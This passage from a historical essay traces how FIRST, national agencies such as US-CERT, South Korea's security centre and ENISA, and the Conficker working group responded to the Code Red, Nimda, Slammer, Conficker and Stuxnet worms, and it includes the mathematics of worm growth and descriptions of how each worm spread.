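Many of FIRST's members work for governments, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (SecurityBrief US, *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence*, 2026). Britain has also paid for some of FIRST's training. But states themselves are not members. Members cooperate voluntarily and vote on the forum's rules. In June 2026, a proposal to shrink the board from ten members to nine failed because it did not win two-thirds of the vote (FIRST, 2026).

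Eleven teams were able to start this arrangement within months of the WANK worm because they did not need a treaty. They could also admit software companies and the universities that run networks, which cannot be parties to a treaty between states. Technical teams can also sometimes cooperate while their governments quarrel. In 2004, when nationalist hackers in China and Korea were often attacking Japanese networks, response teams and internet providers from all three countries held a joint drill. Their governments did not formally agree that the teams should cooperate until a year later.

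FIRST cannot oblige a member to share what it knows or protect its membership from the law of the country where it is incorporated. A treaty might have given it a legal status of its own, so that one government's export rules did not decide who could take part. But a treaty might also have given governments a veto over new members, and it would have taken far longer to negotiate. Whatever the reason for it, excluding teams does practical damage during an outbreak, because a worm can still spread through machines in a country whose teams no longer receive the warnings.

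FIRST also has no authority over those who create worms. States later endorsed a voluntary UN norm against attacking one another's response teams, but the people at FIRST's meetings cannot commit their governments to anything. A defence ministry's response team can join and exchange warnings with hundreds of others without the ministry accepting any limit on the attack code it writes.

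## Speed and the national agency: Code Red, Nimda and SQL Slammer

FIRST's members needed almost four days to put together a global picture of the Melissa virus in 1999. The next large outbreaks left much less time. Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours in July 2001, Nimda followed in September, and SQL Slammer reached most of its targets within ten minutes in January 2003. Over the same years, the United States, South Korea and the European Union made national or regional agencies responsible for preparing for such attacks, though worms were only part of the reason.

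### How fast a worm grows

The epidemic equation given earlier for the share of vulnerable machines can also count the machines themselves:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

*I* is the number of infected machines at time *t*, and dI/dt is the rate of new infections. As before, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, infected or not, and β is the rate at which one infected machine finds them. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. As this share shrinks, more of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected.

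At the start, the bracketed term is close to 1, so *I* grows in proportion to e^(βt). It doubles when e^(βt) = 2, so the doubling time is (ln 2)/β, or about 0.69/β. A worm that starts on one machine infects half of the N vulnerable machines after roughly (ln N)/β.

The usual doubling times are 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer, also called Sapphire. Both appear in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), but neither fits the growth rates that researchers measured. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that each copy of Slammer at first infected about 7 machines a minute, which gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. For Code Red, Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted a rate of 1.6 an hour in *Code-Red*. They gave no doubling time, but that rate implies one of 26 minutes.

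The published figures, 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code Red, are probably values of 1/β, the time in which the number of infected machines grows by a factor of about 2.7. For Slammer, 1/β is 8.6 seconds, and for Code Red it is 37.5 minutes. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a later journal article by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, omits the 8.5 seconds but keeps the 37 minutes.

| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
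|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | about 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Contact rate β | 1.6 per hour | 7 per minute |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Doubling time from ln 2/β | 26 minutes | 5.9 seconds |
| Model's time from one machine to half of *N* | 8 hours | 1.6 minutes |
| Model's time from one machine to 90% of *N* | 9.4 hours | 1.9 minutes |

The last two rows take *N* to be the number of infected machines. The error does not affect the comparison, because Slammer grew about 260 times as fast as Code Red on either set of figures.

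### Code Red and Nimda

Code Red infected computers through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server program. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared in mid-July and spread slowly, because every copy started its random number generator from the same value and so tried the same addresses. A version without that mistake began to spread on 19 July.

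Code Red spread until the 19th of the month, and from the 20th to the 28th every copy was supposed to flood the White House website with traffic. The worm targeted a fixed numeric address, and the White House webmaster changed that address after hearing about the plan. SpaceDaily reported that this was enough to foil the attack.

Defenders had most of a working day to respond on 19 July, but for much of it there was little sign of the worm. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) point out in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that the first 10,000 infections take up most of the time. At Code Red's rate, they take nearly six of the eight hours in the table, although they make up less than 3% of the total. Some internet providers blocked web traffic or warned customers whose machines were spreading the worm, but it stopped that night because it was programmed to.

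It was widely known by then that Code Red would start spreading again on 1 August. Moore and colleagues probed 10,000 of the infected addresses every day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. Despite heavy news coverage, only 32% had done so by the time the worm resumed, and it infected about 275,000 machines that day. The patched share then rose to 64%. In mid-August it was 66% in Britain and 60% in the United States, but 20% in South Korea and 13% in China.

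Patching slowed Code Red's second outbreak, in August. Staniford and colleagues fitted an infection rate of 1.8 an hour to the July traffic recorded at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and 0.7 to its August traffic. Because this rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, they inferred that owners had patched more than half of them. The daily probes, a more direct measure, suggest the share was nearer a third.

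Many of these owners were hard to reach. Infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, even though companies leave web servers on overnight. Moore and colleagues concluded that many of the machines were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. Home users and small businesses also accounted for a large share of the infections. They did not read advisories from response teams, and a system built on trust between specialists had no obvious way to reach them.

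Nimda appeared on 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. It spread in at least five ways. It attacked web servers through a flaw in IIS, emailed itself to addresses it found on infected machines, copied itself into shared folders, and added code to web pages to infect visitors' computers. It also entered through back doors left by other worms, including Code Red II, an unrelated worm from August that used the same flaw as Code Red.

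Nimda's connection attempts at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour. An organisation that blocked web traffic could still be infected by email, because many firewalls let mail through and relied on mail servers to remove anything harmful. Those servers looked for known patterns, so they missed a new worm in its first minutes or hours. Staniford and colleagues wrote the following year that nobody yet knew everything Nimda could do besides spread.

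### Slammer

In July 2001, Staniford warned on a security mailing list that worm authors could "improve significantly on 1.8 compromises/hour", Code Red's rate. Slammer, which appeared eighteen months later, was significantly faster.

SQL Slammer began spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. That was around midnight for most of the continental United States, according to APNIC's *Slammer* (2023). In Seoul it was mid-afternoon. The worm used a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program. A patch for the flaw had been available for six months.

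Slammer spread quickly because it was only 376 bytes long and fitted into one packet, the unit in which the internet carries data. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before it could send itself, so it spent most of its time waiting. Slammer needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection would carry them. Early on, the average was about 4,000 a second, compared with about 11 for Code Red.

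Within about three minutes, Slammer's copies were together sending 55 million packets a second. Growth then levelled off because the connections were full. One infected machine could often fill the link that a whole office shared, so further infections behind that link added nothing to the total, as Vern Paxson explained in a 2004 message, *looking for Slammer infectee access link speeds*. If all 75,000 machines were sending at the peak, they averaged about 730 packets a second each, less than a fifth of the early average.

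In the equation, the infection rate β falls as the number of infected machines, *I*, rises, instead of staying constant. The simple model predicts that Slammer would infect 90% of its targets in under two minutes, but it took about ten. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* adds the network's bandwidth limits to the standard equations and reproduces Slammer's total scanning rate well.

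The full links that slowed Slammer also caused most of its damage. The worm had no payload, but it cut off many sites, led airlines to cancel flights, and disabled the terminals that emergency call staff used in Bellevue, Washington. It also put most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines out of service, according to New Scientist's *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet*.

Many network operators began to filter Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by earlier standards. The filters relieved the networks, but the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. The operators were lucky that it used a port that carried little other important traffic. Moore and colleagues note that if it had used the port for web pages, the filters could have done more harm than the worm.

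Moore and colleagues' quarantine simulations suggest that faster people could not have stopped Slammer. Even if every network could start filtering at once, they would have to do so within two hours to hold a worm like Code Red to 1% of vulnerable machines. If they could only block the addresses of infected machines, they would have twenty minutes. For a worm that sends 1,000 probes a second and has as many vulnerable machines to infect as Code Red, even filtering has to start within two minutes. Slammer comes close to that case, since it sent probes four times as fast but had about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to infect. No response team can take reports, agree on what they mean and send out advice in two minutes.

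Any defence against Slammer had to be in place before the worm started. The most useful step was to install the July 2002 patch. Operators of important networks could also cap the traffic from each machine, so that a few infected ones could not fill a shared link. CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, a comment from Princeton University's technology policy centre, argued that only a widely used automatic shutdown could stop such a worm. But an automatic system can also cut off legitimate traffic by mistake, and it might not be enough. In the quarantine simulations, a worm sending 100 probes a second still reached at least 18% of its targets when the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered it almost instantly.

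Nobody has found Slammer's author or the first machine it infected. *Slammer Worm Dissection* also describes how a small change could have made the worm much worse. If it had stopped after ten minutes, it would have lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines, and defenders would probably have needed hours or days to notice.

### The American strategy and US-CERT

In 2002, Staniford and colleagues called for a national or international "Center for Disease Control" for worms. The American government was already building something similar, for reasons that predated Code Red.

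In 1998 President Clinton issued a directive on protecting critical infrastructure that set up a warning centre at the FBI and encouraged each industry to form a group to share information about attacks. The civilian government also had its own incident response centre. After 11 September 2001 the government quickly reorganised these efforts. That October President Bush created a board for critical infrastructure protection, which began work on a national strategy. In November 2002 the Homeland Security Act created a new department, which took over most of the FBI centre and the government's response centre.

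The White House released a draft of the *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* in September 2002 and published the final version on 14 February 2003, less than three weeks after Slammer. Because the draft came before Slammer, that worm cannot have prompted the strategy. The earlier worms had more influence, and the strategy uses Nimda and Code Red as examples of how fast an attack can spread. It proposes a national response system that government and industry would run together, and rules out federal regulation as the main way to secure private networks.

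The Department of Homeland Security announced US-CERT in September 2003 as a partnership with CERT/CC, the Pittsburgh team formed after the Morris worm. Another worm, Blaster, had spread widely in August and may have hurried the announcement. Even without the 11 September attacks, the government would probably have created some kind of national team, since it already had two centres doing parts of the job. It seems much less likely that it would have put that team in a new cabinet department.

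US-CERT gained little power over private networks. A 2002 law required federal agencies to report security incidents to a central government office, a role US-CERT took on, but companies had no such general duty. US-CERT could warn companies and offer help, much as CERT had done since 1988, but it could not make them install a patch, disconnect a machine or hand over traffic data. Congress did not order a general reporting rule for critical infrastructure until 2022.

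### South Korea after Slammer

South Korea is the clearest case of a worm changing a country's institutions. It had 11% of the machines infected by Code Red and 12% of those infected by Slammer, second only to the United States both times. More than three-quarters of its households had broadband. VOA reported that South Korean officials called Slammer the worst telecommunications breakdown in the country's history.

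The authorities at first suspected a coordinated attack. In *Slammer Afterthought in Korea*, a presentation to colleagues abroad, the network engineer Choi (2003) recalls that Korea Telecom told the press it believed it was facing cyber-terrorism. The communications ministry stepped in, and "it suddenly became all politics from then on".

Choi also disagreed with the ministry about what had gone wrong. The government's report survives in an informal English summary, APSTAR's *Analysis on Internet shutdown by slammer worm on Jan. 25th*. The report put much of the blame on the domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses. South Korea had none of the root servers at the top of that system. According to the report, the worm filled the country's international links, so local name servers could not reach the root servers abroad, and the resulting overload took down Korean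 sites as well. Choi thought it was wrong to blame the root servers. Some providers had only slowed down, and some had made things worse with logging systems that produced many extra name lookups. Most had filters in place within three or four hours.

The diagnosis mattered because the government planned to bring a root server into the country, which would have done little if Choi was right. Its other plans, which included an early warning system based on traffic monitoring and an emergency role for commercial data centres, did not depend on that argument. By April 2003 the ministry was promising to take an active part in preventing further attacks, according to OODA Loop (2003).

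The Korea Internet Security Center opened in December 2003. According to its slides, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2005), it was set up "after slammer worm" because most response teams waited for victims to report incidents, which was too slow for the worms of the time. To test this, the centre connected PCs running one of two versions of Windows to a test network in January 2005, and 90% of them were infected within an hour.

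The law therefore required internet providers and data centres to give the centre information about their traffic and incidents, which was more than US-CERT could demand. With continuous data, the centre could notice a surge in traffic before anyone complained, although a Slammer-like worm would still have spread before its staff could act.

South Korea's new centre built on an information security agency and a national response team that both dated from 1996. Rivalry between ministries influenced the changes, but the attacks of 11 September had no visible influence. According to Choi, the communications ministry, the intelligence service and the defence ministry were competing to take the lead, and none of them seemed to know much about networks. In February 2004 the intelligence service opened its own cyber security centre.

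Some of the new cooperation was still voluntary. In November 2003 the security agency agreed with Microsoft to exchange information "to the fullest extent practicable", and Microsoft (2003) promised staff and software for a centre to analyse flaws. Lawsuits put little pressure on companies. Civic groups sued the government, the internet providers and Microsoft over Slammer, but Choi noted that Korean law did not allow class actions and kept liability very limited.

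### ENISA

The European Union's plans predated all three worms. The European Commission set out a policy on network security in June 2001, a month before Code Red, and in January 2002 the member states' ministers supported the idea of a cyber security task force. The Commission proposed an agency on 11 February 2003, seventeen days after Slammer, which was hardly enough time to draft a law from scratch. Slammer and 11 September may have made governments more willing to agree, but the main argument for the proposal was economic. The Commission worried that differing national security rules would obstruct the single market.

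The law founding the European Network and Information Security Agency (ENISA) took effect in March 2004. Britain challenged the law, arguing that the EU's power to harmonise national laws did not allow it to create a body that only gave advice. The Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 2006.

Britain's description of ENISA's job was reasonably accurate. The agency advised the European Commission and the member states, collected information about risks and encouraged response teams to work together. It did not handle outbreaks itself and had no authority over companies or national agencies. The EU later required telecommunications companies, and then other essential services, to report serious incidents, but left enforcement to national authorities.

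ENISA moved to its headquarters in Crete in 2005. According to GovAI, that was also the last year in which individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. GovAI attributes the change to better security. The new agencies may have helped, but they could not make people secure their own machines. Software makers could do some of that for them. In August 2004, for example, a Microsoft update turned on Windows XP's built-in firewall by default, which protected many home users who had never heard of a response team.

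## An industry coalition that blocked a control channel: Conficker

Conficker, a worm that appeared on 21 November 2008, infected several million Windows computers and made each of them check for new orders every few hours. Unlike Slammer's author, Conficker's author could therefore direct the infected machines as a single network, known as a botnet. The author could have used it for almost anything, but defenders could try to stop the orders from getting through by blocking the checks. A coalition of companies and researchers began doing this in early 2009 and was still doing it more than a year later, without a treaty or a central budget and with little help from any government.

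Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that Conficker used. It released a patch on 23 October 2008, outside its monthly schedule, because attackers had working code to exploit the flaw and could easily turn that code into a worm. But the security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Many people with pirated copies of Windows avoided updates altogether.

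The worm spread quickly. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), an evaluation for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that a monitoring network at SRI International, a research institute, normally recorded about 3,000 infection attempts an hour. Between six in the evening on 20 November and nine the next morning, the rate rose to 115,000. A second version, released on 29 December, also guessed weak passwords and copied itself onto USB sticks. Conficker infected computers at the British defence ministry, the French and German armed forces, and hospitals, where USB sticks reinfected equipment that staff had already cleaned.

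### How the worm received its orders

Older botnets checked a few dozen fixed web addresses for orders, and defenders had learned to shut these down. Conficker's author replaced them with a formula that produced new addresses every day. In *A Foray into Conficker’s Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran took apart the first two versions, A and B, and worked out the formula.

An infected machine first got the date from a popular website, such as Google or Yahoo. It fed the date into a formula whose results look random but are always the same for a given date. It used the results to make 250 domain names, each five to eleven letters followed by an ending such as .com or .org. It then tried the names, ten at a time, until it found a server with a file for it or reached the end of the list. It ran a file only if the file carried the worm author's digital signature. Version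 A went through its list every three hours and version B every two. Version B used different constants in the formula, so the two versions together produced 500 names a day.

Every copy of a given version computed the same daily list of 250 domain names, and both the author and the defenders could compute it too. To send an order, the author only had to register one of the next day's names, for a few dollars, and put a signed file there. Defenders had to get all 250 names to prevent this.

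Because of the signature, registering a domain name was not enough to control the infected machines. A rival who bought one could count the machines that connected to it but could not make them run anything. The defenders also could not use the names they held to send out a removal tool.

### Getting to the addresses first

Defenders had recently tried this on a smaller scale. In November 2008 internet providers cut off the control servers of Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam, and its machines began looking for a computed set of four addresses that changed every three days. The security company FireEye registered these addresses until this became too expensive. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (Krebs, 2009) reports that unknown people took over the registrations the day after FireEye stopped, and that Srizbi went back to sending spam.

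Conficker's lists were much longer, at 500 domain names. Rick Wesson, who ran a small company called Support Intelligence, began buying names in November. The company pointed them at "sinkholes", servers that record which infected machines connect but send them no commands. Registering all 500 names would have cost thousands of dollars a day, according to a Microsoft account reprinted in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*. Metro Silicon Valley's *Conquering Worm* reports that Wesson ran up serious credit card debt. Microsoft and a few other companies contributed money, but one small firm could not keep buying names for long.

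On 28 January 2009 Support Intelligence asked for help from ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's naming system. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives ICANN's account of what followed. The registries, which keep the master list of names under each ending, could help most. A registry can withhold a name from sale, so that nobody has to buy it. But under their contracts with ICANN, the registries for .com, .net and .org could not reserve names on their own initiative.

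On 3 February, people from ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft and several security groups met in Atlanta with VeriSign, Afilias and Neustar, which ran the registries for all five domain endings that version A used. The three companies agreed to block the domain names. ICANN soon waived its fees and the contract terms that hindered the blocking.

Version B had added three country-code domains, and ICANN could not give orders to the countries that controlled them. The registry for Samoa's .ws was already helping. Members worried more about China's .cn because its registry had close ties to the government, but that registry agreed to help soon after a public holiday ended. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that the Chinese authorities took over domain names that already had owners without checking who the owners were. China kept its sinkhole data to itself, and attempts to exchange data with the United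 States caused friction in the group.

These organisations could act together without a treaty because each registry already controlled the domain names under its own ending. Helping also carried little political risk, because the request covered strings of random letters that almost nobody wanted. And since the worm's author was unknown, a country could help without accusing another.

By the time Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group on 12 February, members had registered every domain name the worm would generate over the next ten days. Microsoft also offered $250,000 that day for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author. The press covered the reward far more than it covered the group, but members hardly discussed the reward among themselves.

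The evaluation lists 30 member organisations, including Cisco, Facebook, Symantec and the Russian company Kaspersky. Microsoft later counted more than 300, probably because the group's mailing list had about 300 people by late March. Members contributed staff time, and many worked nights and weekends without pay. Georgia Tech stored the sinkhole data because competing companies regarded it as neutral. The group relied on personal trust, as FIRST had in its early years, and had the same trouble as it grew. Some members feared that the worm's author was reading the main list, and in mid-March the group split into smaller groups.

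### Fifty thousand addresses a day

Within weeks of the announcement, researchers found a thoroughly rewritten version of the worm, usually called C (Microsoft called it D). From 1 April 2009, each machine infected with C would compute 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them country codes. The security company Symantec noted that each machine would try only 500 of these names, chosen at random, once a day.

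| Version | First seen | Names a day | Endings | Names each machine tried | Machines that one missed name could reach in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | up to 250 | all A machines online |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | up to 250 | all B machines online |
| C | late February or early March 2009 | 50,000 | 110 to 116 | 500 | 1% of C machines |

The 1% figure is the chance that a given machine tries a given name, since each machine tries 500 of the 50,000 names. In a botnet of five million machines, 50,000 would try a missed name in a day. Versions A and B together had infected at least five million machines, but C ran on only about a million at its height, so about 10,000 would have tried a missed name.

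If the author obtains *k* names from the day's list, the share of machines that try at least one of them is approximately

1 − 0.99^k

The worm's author would therefore need 69 names to reach half of the machines in one day. Missing a single name was now much less serious, but the blockade was still not easy. If defenders blocked 99.9% of the list, the remaining 50 names would be enough to reach about 40% of the machines.

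Defenders also had to deal with many more registries. ICANN had never tried to contact all the national registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong or led to people with no authority to act. Its staff sent each registry a list of names to block. Some registries refused to block them without a court order, which was difficult because the list changed every day. A few said that domestic rules forbade it, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. According to Microsoft's account in CircleID, all 110 had agreed by 1 April. The Rendon Group says "the vast majority" agreed, which fits better with Piscitello's description of the refusals.

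Some of the domain names that Conficker computed already belonged to someone. Infected machines were due to contact one of Southwest Airlines' addresses on 13 March. The traffic could have brought down the airline's website, so the airline redirected the address to one of the group's sinkholes. If members could not confirm that a site was legitimate, the registry took it down. The Rendon Group found that mistakes were rare and that the owners soon got their sites back. Still, private companies were closing websites without oversight from a regulator.

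The group's most serious errors involved version B's much shorter list. On 10 and 17 March members failed to register some names on it, and the author used those names to upgrade machines to C. (The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another.) In all, the author moved nearly a million machines to C that month, and one member wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c".

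News coverage increased as 1 April approached, the day machines infected with Conficker C would start using the longer list. Nothing happened that day, and the group had not expected a disaster, because the date in the code was only the first day the author could use the new names.

### Updates that needed no address

Version C could also receive updates without contacting any web address. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes how this worked. Each machine infected with C searched the internet for others. When two connected, they compared the version numbers of the latest files they held. The one with the newer file sent it to the other, which checked the signature and could then run the file and pass it on. Conficker's author could therefore distribute a new file by putting it on only a few machines. An infected machine used the address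 list only if this peer-to-peer system failed to start or had no file to share.

Defenders had no comparable way to block these exchanges. In early April the author used the new system to send C machines a spam program and fake antivirus software, which scares people into paying to remove infections that do not exist. The update that delivered them deleted itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group thought the author had probably rented the machines to a criminal group. By the time of the evaluation, the author had not tried to update the machines again.

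Some members suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up their time. Even if they were, the blockade mattered for versions A and B, which were on several times as many machines and had no peer-to-peer network. As far as Porras and colleagues knew in September 2009, the worm's author had never managed to upgrade any machine running version A. Blocking the 500 names a day under eight endings was therefore both the easiest and the most valuable part of the blockade.

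### What the evaluation found

The Rendon Group based its evaluation on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed the draft, so the evaluation largely reflects their views. All but one called the working group a success, or a qualified one, at slowing the worm and keeping its author from using it for a major attack. The damage the working group prevented is harder to estimate. The Rendon Group thought the worm's author had not tried very hard, and that the publicity alone might have deterred an attack.

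Members bluntly admitted that they had failed to clean up the infected machines. One year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still had version A or B. The group did not set up a team for this work until after 1 April, and it had no authority over the machines' owners. Members contacted internet providers through people they happened to know. Some companies sold cleaning services to individual providers, but nobody was paying to clean up the internet as a whole.

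The American government funded SRI's analysis of the worm, and the FBI took part in the Atlanta meeting, so one member was a little harsh in summing up the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". But US-CERT, the national team that was supposed to coordinate this kind of response, had nobody on the group's mailing list until mid-March, almost four months after the worm appeared. Officials collected the members' findings and gave little in return, and some presented the research in classified briefings without saying whose it was. In May 2009 President Obama criticised "the disorganized response to Conficker", and members took him to mean the government's response, not theirs.

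The evaluation gives several reasons for this. The government had no formal channel for receiving warnings from outside experts, so agencies heard different things from different friends. One interviewee said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency had no system for sorting out what information they could share with outsiders. President Obama's explanation was that no single official or agency had enough authority.

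Members also disagreed about whether they wanted more government involvement. Several wanted the government to play a supporting role, because they thought American leadership would politicise cooperation with other countries. Their concern was reasonable, since China's registry might have found it harder to accept a request from the Department of Homeland Security than one from ICANN.

The recommendations, which the group's core members helped to write, were mostly practical:

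- Governments should set up an official channel for warnings and share information in both directions.
- Future groups should agree early on who makes decisions and how members may use shared data.
- They should hire two or three people to keep track of daily tasks, which volunteers with full-time jobs had struggled to do.
- They should plan for a long effort from the start.

Some interviewees also wanted changes to the law. They worried that competition law might prevent rival companies from working together against an attack. Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who later led the group, complained that laws against running programs on other people's computers also stopped defenders from sending out a cure.

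Nobody recommended a permanent organisation to deal with every threat, because members expected the next threat to need different people. But relying on volunteers had a drawback. While they worked on Conficker, criminals were using another program, Zeus, to steal from bank accounts. "One reason Zeus got so big was we were all working on Conficker", one member said.

ICANN turned its improvised waiver into a permanent, expedited procedure that registries for endings such as .com can use to request relief from their contracts during an attack. Piscitello warned, however, that blocking lists of domain names does not scale. A worm's author can lengthen the list by changing a few lines of code, while each additional registry adds work, cost and another chance of error. By the time of the evaluation, some national registries had said they would stop blocking version C's names.

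### The machines that stayed infected

Because the sinkholes kept running, researchers could follow the clean-up for years. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed the records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. A machine's internet address may change every day, so a weekly count of addresses can include the same machine several times. To limit this error, they used the average number of addresses in an hour. Infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries and then shrank by a steady percentage. In the median country the weekly rate of decline was 0.009, which gives a yearly fall of

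1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 37%

Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years. In many countries it disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows that it infected.

Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, had national schemes that helped internet providers notify customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker faster than others. Software piracy and the general level of computer development accounted for 78% of the variation in how badly countries were affected at the peak.

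Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because the working group had made it harmless. If so, the success of the blockade weakened the case for cleaning up infected machines. This would have been short-sighted, because a machine with Conficker was open to other infections. About 15% of the addresses recorded for a later botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the records day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses.

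Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, wrote that up to 500,000 machines were still exposed. If the clean-up had continued at 37% a year, fewer than 200,000 would have been left by then. Either the decline had slowed or the two estimates counted different things.

The Rendon Group said that several later working groups, which it did not name, copied the Conficker group's division into specialised teams. Defenders also used sinkholes against GameOver Zeus. Asghari and colleagues described that effort as a tug of war with the attackers, who, unlike Conficker's author, had not abandoned their botnet.

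The police came closest to the people behind Conficker in June 2011. IT World Canada reported that Ukraine's security service carried out 19 raids and interviewed 16 people over a $72 million fraud. Those interviewed reportedly said they had used the worm to spread fake antivirus software. Krebs on Security cautioned that it was unclear how large a part the worm had played. The worm can hardly have accounted for most of the money, because the ring infected about 960,000 computers over three years, according to CRN's *FBI Busts International Scareware Rings*, while Conficker's April 2009 update ran for less than four weeks on a botnet of about a million computers.

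The FBI took part in the same operation. Dark Reading's *Two Fake AV Rings Busted By FBI In 'Operation Trident Tribunal'* (2011) says it led to the indictment and arrest of two Latvians, but they were accused of a separate fraud worth about $2 million. More than seven years after the outbreak, Cluley wrote in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* that the worm's creators were still at large and that Microsoft had apparently never paid the reward. Some analysts had suspected a state, but the Rendon Group found little public evidence for that, and no government had anyone to accuse.

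## Diplomatic silence after a state's worm escaped: Stuxnet

In June 2010 an antivirus company in Belarus found a worm, later named Stuxnet, designed to sabotage industrial equipment. Most of the infected computers were in Iran, where the worm damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz nuclear plant. Two years later the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it. Governments now had two named suspects, unlike with Conficker, but there is no public record of any government bringing a formal complaint against either country.

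### A worm for computers that were not on the internet

Factories and power plants run their machinery with programmable logic controllers, small computers that switch motors and valves on and off. Engineers program many of these controllers from Windows computers, using Step 7 software from the German company Siemens. At a sensitive site, those Windows computers are usually not connected to the internet, so a worm that guessed internet addresses, as Slammer did, would not reach them.

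Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* explains how Stuxnet reached isolated computers. The worm copied itself onto USB drives and used a flaw in how Windows displays shortcut icons, so opening the drive's folder was enough to start it. Within an office network, it spread through shared folders, a flaw in the printing service and the same flaw that Conficker had used. It also copied itself into Step 7 project files, which engineers pass to one another. When two copies met on the same network, the older one updated itself from the newer, so a new version could reach machines with no outside connection.

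Stuxnet could contact two control servers, whose web addresses looked like those of football sites, but its developers could not count on reaching it that way inside a plant isolated from the internet, so they put everything it needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. Blocking the control channel, which had worked against most Conficker machines, would not have protected the centrifuges.

Stuxnet's developers were much more careful about what the worm damaged. It looked for a controller connected to frequency converters, which set the speed of a motor, made by either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It acted only if the motors were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, much faster than most industrial motors. The centrifuges at Natanz normally ran at 1,064 hertz. Stuxnet raised them to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then returned them to normal. Twenty-seven days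 later it slowed them drastically for 50 minutes. Throughout, it showed the operators normal readings.

According to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, the worm put nearly 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges out of use. Iran replaced them quickly, and its output of enriched uranium did not fall in 2010.

These checks controlled the damage but did not stop the worm from copying itself. Stuxnet could install itself on any 32-bit computer running a common version of Windows, whether or not there was a controller nearby. Its developers did limit its spread in two ways. A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three machines, and the worm would not install itself after 24 June 2012.

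Stuxnet's limit of three infections per drive and its built-in end date could not keep it in Iran. A worm keeps growing if each infected machine infects slightly more than one other on average, so three per drive was plenty, and Stuxnet had other ways to spread. The end date came two years after the worm's discovery and depended on each computer's clock. In December 2012, six months after that date, an Iranian news agency reported a Stuxnet attack on a power plant in the south of the country. If the report was right, either someone had changed the worm or the clocks were wrong.

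### Where it went and how it got out

Symantec began monitoring traffic to the worm's control servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected machines, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% of the machines were in Iran. An early Symantec breakdown gave these shares, rounded here to whole numbers:

| Country | Share of infected machines |
|---|---|
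| Iran | 59% |
| Indonesia | 18% |
| India | 8% |
| Azerbaijan | 3% |
| United States | 2% |
| Pakistan | 1% |
| All others | 9% |

The count left out every machine that could not reach the control servers, including those on the closed networks the worm targeted. New infections in Iran disappeared from the data on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked connections to the servers. Kaspersky instead counted infections among users of its home-computer products, and ranked India first and Iran third. That ranking probably reflects where Kaspersky had customers more than where the worm had spread.

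Each copy of Stuxnet carried a record of the machines it had passed through, so researchers could trace its spread unusually well. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010, in one case twelve hours after they finished building that version of the worm. The records listed 1,800 different network domains. Symantec concluded that the worm had spread beyond the five organisations through organisations they worked with.

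In 2012, the *New York Times* reported instead that an error in an update had let the worm move onto the computer of an engineer at Natanz, who later connected the computer to the internet at home.

Symantec's account is better supported, because other researchers could check the records in the samples. It also fits how Stuxnet spread. The worm moved over local networks and by USB drive, so one laptop going online at home would not explain infections in 1,800 domains. But both accounts agree that an update mattered. The March 2010 version, the first to use the shortcut flaw, caused 69% of the infections that Symantec traced, or roughly 8,300, all of which went back to a single machine. Symantec warned that its samples might not be representative.

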